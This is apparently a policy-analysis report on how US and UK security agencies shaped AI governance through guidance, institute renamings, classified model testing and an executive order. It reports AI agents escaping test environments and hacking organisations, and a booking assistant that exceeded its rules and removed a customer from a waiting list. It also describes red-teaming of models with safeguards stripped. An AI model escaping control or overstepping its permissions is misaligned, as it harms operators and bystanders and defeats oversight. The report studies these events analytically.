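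Yet the agencies also describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" and say that organisations should handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. Most of the remedies are familiar, such as limiting permissions, keeping logs and isolating parts of a network. A few concern how developers train and test agents, including ways to detect the shortcut in the updates example. The guidance mentions bias only in passing.

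The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, is closer to a speech. In it, the leaders of six cyber agencies told boards and executives that frontier models would transform hacking and that the timeline was "not years, it is months". The threat is attackers who use AI, whether or not their targets use it. But the leaders asked companies to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install updates faster, replace outdated systems, tighten access and rehearse for incidents, and admitted that these actions "are not new". A Copenhagen School scholar would find a threat and plenty of urgency, but no exceptional measure. The statement also came two and a half years after the first joint guidelines, so it looks more like a summary of existing routine than the start of it.

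In October 2026 the NSA and CISA went further in guidance written with NIST's testing centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits.

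If a hacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agencies do not call it a control incident, because someone instructed the agent. They explain in a footnote that the AI system causes a control incident, while a cybersecurity incident happens to a system or to information. The attacker had been central to the problem in April 2024, but this new official category leaves out incidents caused by an attacker.

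Events over the summer probably explain much of this change. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). But the agencies had already started to widen their view of risk in May, when the agent guidance named goal misalignment and deception.

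These security professionals added a risk that has no enemy behind it, which counts against a simple version of the Paris School's argument, in which they drop any such risk. They relied largely on the tools they had, and the October practices explicitly build on existing cybersecurity methods. An agent that breaks its limits becomes an "incident" to be detected, contained and reported. This helps with responding to an escape, but it is not a way to find out why the model behaved as it did.

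The audience for the NSA's guidance widened along with the risks it covered. In 2024 the agency said that its guidance was intended for national security purposes but applied to anyone who brought AI into a managed environment. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged "all organizations" that use the technology to adopt the new practices, although the agency has a fairly narrow set of legal clients.

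### How advice becomes a norm

None of this guidance is binding, though advice can still become difficult to refuse. In *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, CISA only "encourages" organisations to apply the April 2024 document, and the signatories offer the text "as is", without guarantees.

The guidance reaches developers partly through contracts. The April document recommends that organisations consider security requirements when they write contracts for AI products, and that they require the main developer to supply a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. A developer that wants to sell to an organisation following this advice has to supply one, regardless of its own view of the NSA.

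The agencies also recommend that organisations hire outside experts to audit an AI system before using it. Auditors need a list of things to check, and a list from seven government agencies is convenient and easy to defend. Many of its items carry reference codes from security goals that CISA and NIST were already promoting. After a break-in, a customer's lawyer could use the same list to ask why the company had skipped a step that the government recommended.

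Other organisations also reuse the text. When the New Zealand agency released the April 2024 document, it repeated whole passages on its own website (NCSC-NZ, 2024). GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Australian agency applied its guidance on AI agents to an incident at a gym. An AI assistant had changed a booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The agency already had a category for the incident, although there was no attacker and only a place in a gym class was at stake.

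Businesses have also responded to the guidance. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) told clients to expect "increasing compliance expectations" and to keep records that would help them defend their decisions. *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies' Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, from the consultancy Forrester, predicted that the agent guidance would be adopted and linked it to Forrester's own framework. *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT*, from the security vendor Nozomi Networks, matched the October practices to the kind of monitoring the company sells.

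All of this is evidence that others reuse the guidance, but it doesn't show that organisations have adopted it. Law firms, consultancies and vendors make money when clients believe a standard is coming, so their predictions are weak evidence that one has arrived. A count of contracts that quote the guidance, audits that used it, or organisations that changed their systems because of it would be better evidence, but none is available. Advice could plausibly become a norm in this way, and parts of the process are visible, but nobody has shown how far it has gone for AI guidance.

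### The case for the agencies

The NSA's focus on cybersecurity is hard to fault, because a narrow document can be a sign that an agency is staying within its job. The NSA knows a great deal about how foreign intelligence services break into computers but has no special knowledge of lending or medicine. If it published advice on fair lending, critics could reasonably say that an intelligence agency was taking over civilian policy.

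The danger to AI systems is also real. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were running "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI companies. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. It can copy much of the other model's ability without access to its weights, so securing the weights would not stop it. But the April 2024 document also told operators to watch for attempts to extract data from a model or collect its responses in bulk, advice that looks well chosen two years later.

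Poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted data or hidden instructions in a model, is harder to notice than theft because the owner still has the model and it may work normally most of the time. Checking where data and models came from is dull, but it is one of the few defences and protects the system's users as well as its owner.

The guidance is mostly good advice about part of the problem. Its three aims matter more when the agency giving the advice also has power over AI models, as the NSA has had since June 2026, because a company can ignore a checklist more easily than a government review. The defence of the guidance also depends on another office studying the risks that security agencies leave out. In 2024 the obvious candidates were the civilian AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had just set up.

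## How did the British and American AI safety institutes change?

Neither institute has kept "safety" in its name. Britain replaced the word with "security" in February 2025. The United States replaced it with "standards and innovation" that June, and changed the name again in autumn 2026 after President Trump told the government to call AI "super intelligence". Names are easy to change, so the new ones don't show whether each institute's bosses, powers, partners and duties changed too.

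### Britain's institute

The British institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that Rishi Sunak's government set up to study the most capable AI models. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of his international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute has been part of the science ministry throughout.

Peter Kyle, the science secretary in the Labour government that followed, explained the change to "security" in a written statement on 24 February 2025, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). He wrote that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit" and the priorities "they have always focussed ...". These were serious risks "with security implications", such as AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that the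 work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. His department dealt with those questions elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

However, Kyle also announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, on "a range of crime and security issues". The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and "the national security community", including the National Cyber Security Centre, though some of these ties may have existed already. The criminal misuse team gave "security" a wide meaning, since fraud, for example, is usually a police matter and rarely threatens the state. Balzacq and colleagues described a similar mixing of police and defence work in Europe from the 1970s.

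Citing the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from human enemies, and that the country must not ignore them. Although he took "safety" out of the institute's name, he therefore kept within its remit, at least on paper, one of the risks that AI researchers most associate with the word.

### The American institute before its renaming

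The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, said in March 2024 that the institute would work on reducing the risks of AI models and on watermarks, which help people tell synthetic content from real. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to collaborate with the institute on safety evaluations.

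On 20 November 2024 the institute brought in security agencies by setting up and chairing a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its first members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, included the Defense Department and its NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and its cyber agency CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and assess risks in areas ranging from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

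The American AI Safety Institute was thus working with the NSA more than six months before it was renamed. The Paris School would expect this, because it looks for security practices before security labels. But the taskforce carried out an instruction from the president, a National Security Memorandum on AI, rather than starting with lower-level officials.

### Lutnick's renaming

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that for too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". He said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while making sure that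 commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

In an opinion piece the next day, Paulo Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory". It is less contradictory if Lutnick was rejecting limits on what American companies could build but still wanted the government to look for weapons risks and foreign sabotage.

Four of CAISI's six duties in the same announcement are mainly about security, which supports that interpretation. CAISI was to help make AI systems more secure and to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", though it would lead only unclassified tests. It was also to search adversaries' AI systems for covert influence and backdoors (hidden ways into a system), and to develop tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

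The remaining two duties were closer to trade policy. CAISI was to compare American AI with that of the country's rivals and track the competition between them. It was also to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help the United States dominate international AI standards. It would also be the industry's main point of contact in the government.

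This does not fit the Copenhagen account well. Lutnick criticized securitization, accusing other people of using national security as a pretext, in the same statement that gave CAISI mostly security work.

By March 2026 CAISI was describing itself rather differently. In a presentation that month, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five focus areas in this order: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The order is weak evidence of how staff spend their time, but it suggests what CAISI wanted its audience to notice.

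### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, but almost immediately chose Chris Fall instead. Mitchell reports that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department changed its mind, but The Hill, cited in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), reports that the White House pushed him out four days into the job because of ties to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

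Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and held several posts at the Office of Naval Research, resigned as director of CAISI after about three months, as Bennet reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on 20 July without giving a reason, but an official said that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026), also became acting head of CAISI. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still lacked one in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

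The office's leaders mostly do not look like the choices of security officials, who would normally put someone from their own field in charge. Fall comes closest, having spent years in naval research and a period handling defence programmes at the White House science office, but much of Fall's career was in science administration. Burns and Raman do not fit the pattern at all. If The Hill is right, Burns lost the job over a political quarrel with a company, which a theory based on routine work does little to explain.

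CAISI may also have been losing influence to other offices. PYMNTS notes that the White House did not name CAISI among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information.

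### The consortium and the international network

NIST also ran the AI Safety Institute Consortium, announced in November 2023, to let companies, universities and other organisations help develop standards. It grew from about 200 members to about 280. It is unclear what the members did, because NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

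On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. NIST announced that the consortium would now focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote the use of American AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended a similar shift the year before.

Four of the six new task groups do general technical work, such as drafting testing standards and writing templates for documenting models. For the fifth, NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security. The sixth, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, works with IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Its name still includes "bias", but its purpose is to help intelligence analysts rely on language models, so its members study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning.

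Much of the consortium's earlier work would continue, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. Under the rules in the FAQs, members must use only a fixed description of the consortium in public and send NIST any opinion article for clearance. These rules may be partly meant to stop companies from using their membership as advertising, since the fixed description includes a statement that NIST does not endorse anyone's products.

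The international network changed its name too. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when the United States was preparing to host its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. In a later news item, NIST calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security."

### The extra letter in CAISSI

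By October 2026 CAISI had become CAISSI. NIST's web page for the centre is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The second S stands for "super", not "safety" or "security", and the A, which used to be part of "AI", now stands for "advancing".

The change followed the White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Trump had tried out the idea at the United Nations, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence.

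Agencies moved quickly, and by the day after the order, NIST's AI topic page, which dates from 2017, had the title "Super intelligence". Reuters was using "CAISSI" by 12 October.

The order kept the legal definition, so SI means whatever American law already defines as AI, although Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. On 24 November, CAISSI put out a draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help that a model gives people beyond what they already know. "SI" in the title refers to the kind of models that NIST was calling AI in September, and does not mean that they have overtaken human intelligence.

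CAISSI's duties also match, almost word for word, those Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". In this case a president's speech did come before a change in the bureaucracy, but it was about branding and described no threat.

### What changed besides the names

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Science ministry throughout | Commerce Department, within NIST, throughout; White House plan in October 2026 to supervise three senior officials |
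| Power over companies | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary agreements |
| Partners | New joint work with the Home Office; stated plans to work with defence and cyber agencies | Defense, Energy and Homeland Security from November 2024; more than ten agencies by May 2026 |
| Hiring | A new team on criminal misuse | A public call for AI experts |
| Stated mission | Serious risks "with security implications", which Kyle called unchanged | From reducing the risks of models to finding national security risks, helping industry and opposing foreign rules |

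The evidence on hiring is limited. In NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the centre offered federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with non-profit organisations to people who could help carry out the AI Action Plan. These fairly open routes do not suggest that the centre wanted only people with security backgrounds.

The duties and reporting line of Britain's institute changed a little in February 2025, when it gained a team and a partner ministry. The American institute's stated duties changed more, though its security partnerships were already in place. Neither renaming meets the rule suggested earlier for turning AI into a security issue, because Kyle and Lutnick both described threats but gave no security agency a say in which models a company could release.

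### Was it only a label?

Some observers thought the American renaming changed very little. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed it as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). A stronger version of this argument is that officials chose the new names to protect the work, because "safety" had become a liability and an office that tests for bioweapons is easier to defend if its name mentions standards or security.

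There is good evidence that some of the work continued. In February 2025 the American institute announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The partnership outlasted both of the institute's renamings, and in October 2026 it produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

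Continuity does not show why the office was renamed, though. An official who renamed an office to protect it from hostile superiors would have good reason not to write that down. Carson's group was also asking Congress to give CAISI enough resources and authority, so it had an interest in describing the centre as already supported by both parties.

The Scale partnership also suggests that continuity and a move into security are compatible. The company had asked which area of *national security* to start with, and the government picked chemistry. Work of this kind could continue under three names because it had been about security from the start. Kyle said much the same about Britain, although a minister has reason to play down a change of name.

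Others thought the American institute had turned toward innovation and trade. In another opinion piece, Carvao (2025) contrasted an older emphasis on long-term risk and public accountability with one that puts "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, likewise called the renaming "more than cosmetic". The consortium's new aims, the March 2026 focus areas, and an agreement to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI products support this view.

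Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) probably described the change most accurately, as a pivot towards both national security and deregulation. CAISI's tests of Chinese models, such as its 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, show why the two are difficult to separate. If such a test finds a real flaw, the result protects American users from a foreign system and also helps American companies sell their own models.

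The two institutes, the consortium and the network all dropped "safety" from their names, but only Britain added "security", which a general move into security would not explain. Kyle assured Parliament that his institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech, and less than four months later Lutnick complained of censorship. Both men were apparently responding to critics who took "AI safety" to mean a plan to control what people could say. This political dispute may explain the new names better than security does. The testing partnerships that began in 2024 are better evidence than the names of how security agencies came to share the work.

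## What happens when AI models are tested in classified settings?

In April 2024, seven months before the TRAINS taskforce existed, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started testing Anthropic's AI model Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret setting. The NNSA is the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Its officials wanted to know whether the model would help someone misuse nuclear technology, for instance to build a weapon. They later tested the model's successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic says it was the first frontier lab to take part in such a test, but it did not disclose what the officials found.

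### Why some tests are secret

Checking whether a chatbot's answer about bomb design would work can require classified knowledge. A physicist without a clearance can compare the answer with textbooks, but textbooks leave out many of the details that matter. A weapons scientist who knows those details can't publicly mark the answer correct, because that would confirm a secret. The test questions are sensitive too, since they reveal what testers worry about most, and a bomb-maker could use them to decide what to look up. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) gives this sensitivity as the reason the government did the nuclear testing itself.

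Secrecy is harder to justify in biology and chemistry, where more of the relevant knowledge is in scientific journals. In the same report, Anthropic describes small trials in which its employees and outside participants tried to plan how to acquire a bioweapon, some with a model's help and some with only the internet. Even the best plan from someone using a model had mistakes that would have made it fail. Recognising the mistakes took expertise, but Anthropic could still publish the overall result. DualChem, the chemistry test that FedScoop covered in October 2026, is also public. A government may still have secret knowledge about biological weapons, such as what a foreign programme has tried, and a test that used this knowledge would have to be secret.

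### How a test runs

A company first signs an agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these memoranda are not legally binding. MeriTalk reported that the institute, by then called CAISI, renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

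The administration has not disclosed the terms of the agreements, but its public descriptions of them have changed. In 2024, NIST wrote about "AI safety research" across "a range of risk areas". NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* emphasizes national security and says one purpose is to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition".

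The company then hands over a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can get information the safeguards would normally block. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them documents on how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses.

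Testers need clearances for classified tests. NNSA used its own staff for the nuclear work, and the Energy Department's national laboratories took part too. CAISI can also bring in evaluators from other agencies, who give feedback through TRAINS.

The model also has to run somewhere secure, because if testers typed secret questions into a company's ordinary website, the questions would end up on the company's computers. Axios reported that Anthropic relied on its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. Few suitable places exist. In June 2026, NNSA and Amazon Web Services launched the first cloud with organisation-wide approval for secret nuclear weapons data (NNSA, 2026). NNSA intends it for engineering and scientific work and has not announced plans to test commercial models there.

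Finally, the testers share some findings with the company. This is easiest when the test is unclassified, as the best-documented examples appear to have been. In July 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic used the US and UK institutes' tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet when deciding which level of safety measures the model needed. After a classified test, officials first have to work out what they are allowed to tell the company.

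By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST did not report how many took place in classified settings. The number could be small, because Lutnick had told CAISI to lead only unclassified tests.

### Turning secret results into a filter

The nuclear tests produced one result that outsiders can examine. After NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude, the agency listed signs that a conversation might be about building a nuclear weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. In 2025 Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email, and the company published the results.

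NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts based on examples from NNSA. The agency then checked the classifier's labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct.

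These figures are good, but the test included too few harmless prompts to rule out a substantial false-alarm rate. The classifier's only errors were missed harmful prompts. These made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of the whole set, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. That leaves roughly 80 harmless prompts in a set of about 300. By a standard statistical rule, zero false alarms in 80 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 per cent.

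In real conversations, very few people who mention nuclear weapons are trying to build one. If 100 conversations in a million are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it would catch about 95 of the dangerous conversations and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it used the classifier on a share of real traffic. The classifier flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic wrote that the classifier performed well in real use, but the company gave no error rates.

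### The British version

The tests that UK AISI has described are also voluntary, and they give its staff a lot of access. From May 2025, UK AISI staff tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal policies, the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and "helpful-only" models with some protections removed. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers would not have this kind of help, so they might find the same weaknesses much harder to discover.

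The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has specialists in attacks on machine learning on its staff, and its work is meant to inform governments and help companies improve security, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. NIST (2025) confirmed that AISI did some of this work jointly with CAISI.

The roles of Britain's security bodies are much less clear. When Peter Kyle renamed the institute, he said it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. The laboratory could offer knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, and the centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, could offer knowledge of foreign hackers. But OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI mention neither in their accounts of the 2025 tests. The laboratory and the centre might supply secret test questions, judge answers or just give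 advice. They might have had no part in these tests.

### Who counts as an expert

In Bourdieu's terms, access to secrets is a form of capital, and classified testing makes that access more valuable. An NNSA official, Wendin Smith, told Axios in 2024 that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". Anthropic's national security policy lead, Marina Favaro, agreed that the federal government had "unique expertise". A university physicist might understand nuclear weapons and AI very well, but would still need a clearance to take part or see the results.

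But NNSA also relied on the company whose model it was testing. Anthropic shared its methods for finding and reducing other weapons risks, such as biological ones, and NNSA adapted them.

The agencies also compete with each other. In April 2026 the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities, but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA helps defend the civilian networks that such a model might be used to attack. In May the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The Paris School would predict this kind of rivalry. The winner would gain early access to the models and influence over what the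 government considers dangerous.

Companies may also gain. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) argues that participating companies help define what "safe AI" means for national security. It quotes Ram Varadarajan, the head of the security company Acalvio, predicting that security clearances will become as important to an AI company's value as its computing power. Varadarajan sells security products, and nobody has shown that investors value clearances this way. But a company with cleared staff and access to a secure cloud would find it easier to work with NNSA than a start-up with neither, regardless of which company's model was safer.

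### How a voluntary test becomes expected

The testing agreements are voluntary, but once most competitors take part, a company that refuses has to explain why. Officials have not used the agreements to block a release, but the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that the reviews could affect how and when new models reach the public. Five companies had signed by May 2026. SecureWorld described them as every major American frontier lab, although Meta was not among them. Anthropic lists testing by the British and American institutes among its regular practices. By August, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all the models", according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

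Routine does not explain the growth from two companies to five very well. The Washington Examiner linked the May agreements to alarm in Washington about what frontier models, particularly Mythos, could do. SecureWorld noted that the agreements came a day after the New York Times reported that the administration was considering mandatory reviews, so companies may have signed partly to avoid something stricter. Routine better explains the form of the response, since officials could adapt their existing agreements from 2024. This fits Bourbeau's suggestion that a crisis can set a direction and routine can then entrench it.

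On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and none had found a universal way around them. The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that it considered narrow and minor.

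About two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company had worked with the government to address the risks (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 then returned worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that its researchers considered them "extraordinarily strong".

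Much of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in presenting the order as a mistake. Still, the events suggest why a company might treat a voluntary test as necessary. Testing before the launch did not protect Anthropic from the order, which relied on export controls rather than the testing agreement. But after the order, it helped that a government office knew the model and could vouch for its safeguards.

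The NNSA tests fit the rule suggested earlier for turning AI into a security issue, because they dealt with nuclear weapons and only people with a clearance could see the results. The 2024 agreements fit it less clearly. They gave the government early knowledge of new models but let the companies decide whether to release them.

### Can anyone check the results?

Cleared government scientists seem best placed to test AI models for nuclear weapons risks. A company testing alone would lack the knowledge to judge the answers, and if it acquired that knowledge, the secrets could leak from one more place. Officials can also turn some of what they learn into a practical safeguard, as the classifier shows, without publishing the secrets behind it.

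OpenAI argues more broadly that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems, because no American state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. This is plausible for weapons, but OpenAI also wants a single set of national rules, which would spare it from dealing with different rules in each state. The argument also supports government testing more than secret testing, since CAISI and UK AISI found real weaknesses and the companies could publish a fair amount about them.

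When tests are secret, outsiders cannot tell a thorough one from a poor one. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what such assessments increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. For the NNSA tests, the public knows the names of the models and roughly how long the work lasted, but little else on that list. If officials announced that a model had passed, outsiders could not tell whether it lacked dangerous knowledge or the testers had asked the wrong questions.

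It is also hard to see what testers left out. One gap became public in August 2026, when the White House told developers that its new voluntary testing programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that on the same day a senior official was promoting American open-source AI abroad. Gaps inside a classified test, such as a type of weapon that nobody asked about, would be much harder to find. Even unclassified results may become scarcer. In June a senator asked about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (*CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd's office, 2026).

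President Trump ordered the NSA's classified cyber tests of AI models in June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. As a partial remedy, it proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff, act as independent assessors. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

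This would probably catch some errors. The centres do not depend on money from AI companies, but they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking. Their reports on classified tests would presumably be classified too.

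## How did the NSA come to decide which AI models need government review?

At the start of May 2026, officials had not settled whether the NSA would have any say over commercial AI models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes two plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without being able to block their release. The White House's cyber office was working on a rule requiring the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, seems to combine the two plans. It gives the government early access to models but no power to block them, and part of the Defense Department does the testing.

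### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft of the order asked companies for 90 days of early access. Trump rejected it hours before the signing ceremony planned for May, saying that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, reportedly led the opposition to the draft. The final order asked for up to 30 days. Sacks called this "a game changer" because companies could take part "without delaying new model releases".

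That is plausible if a company already spends the last month before a launch on its own tests. A month might still be a significant delay for a company racing to release before a rival.

The public argument was mostly about how long the review would take. In May, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed about who would judge the models, but neither Trump nor Sacks mentioned that issue when giving reasons for changing the text. Industry's allies got a shorter review, and the NSA still got a central role in it.

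### What Section 3 says

Much of the order is about defending government computers. The part that matters most to AI companies is Section 3.

Clause 3(a) requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. The tasks in this one are secret, but they might include finding an unknown flaw in a program or breaking into a practice network. The agencies must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They have to consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST. A centre at NIST had been testing commercial models since 2024.

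The clause then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department. This list is shorter and does not include NIST.

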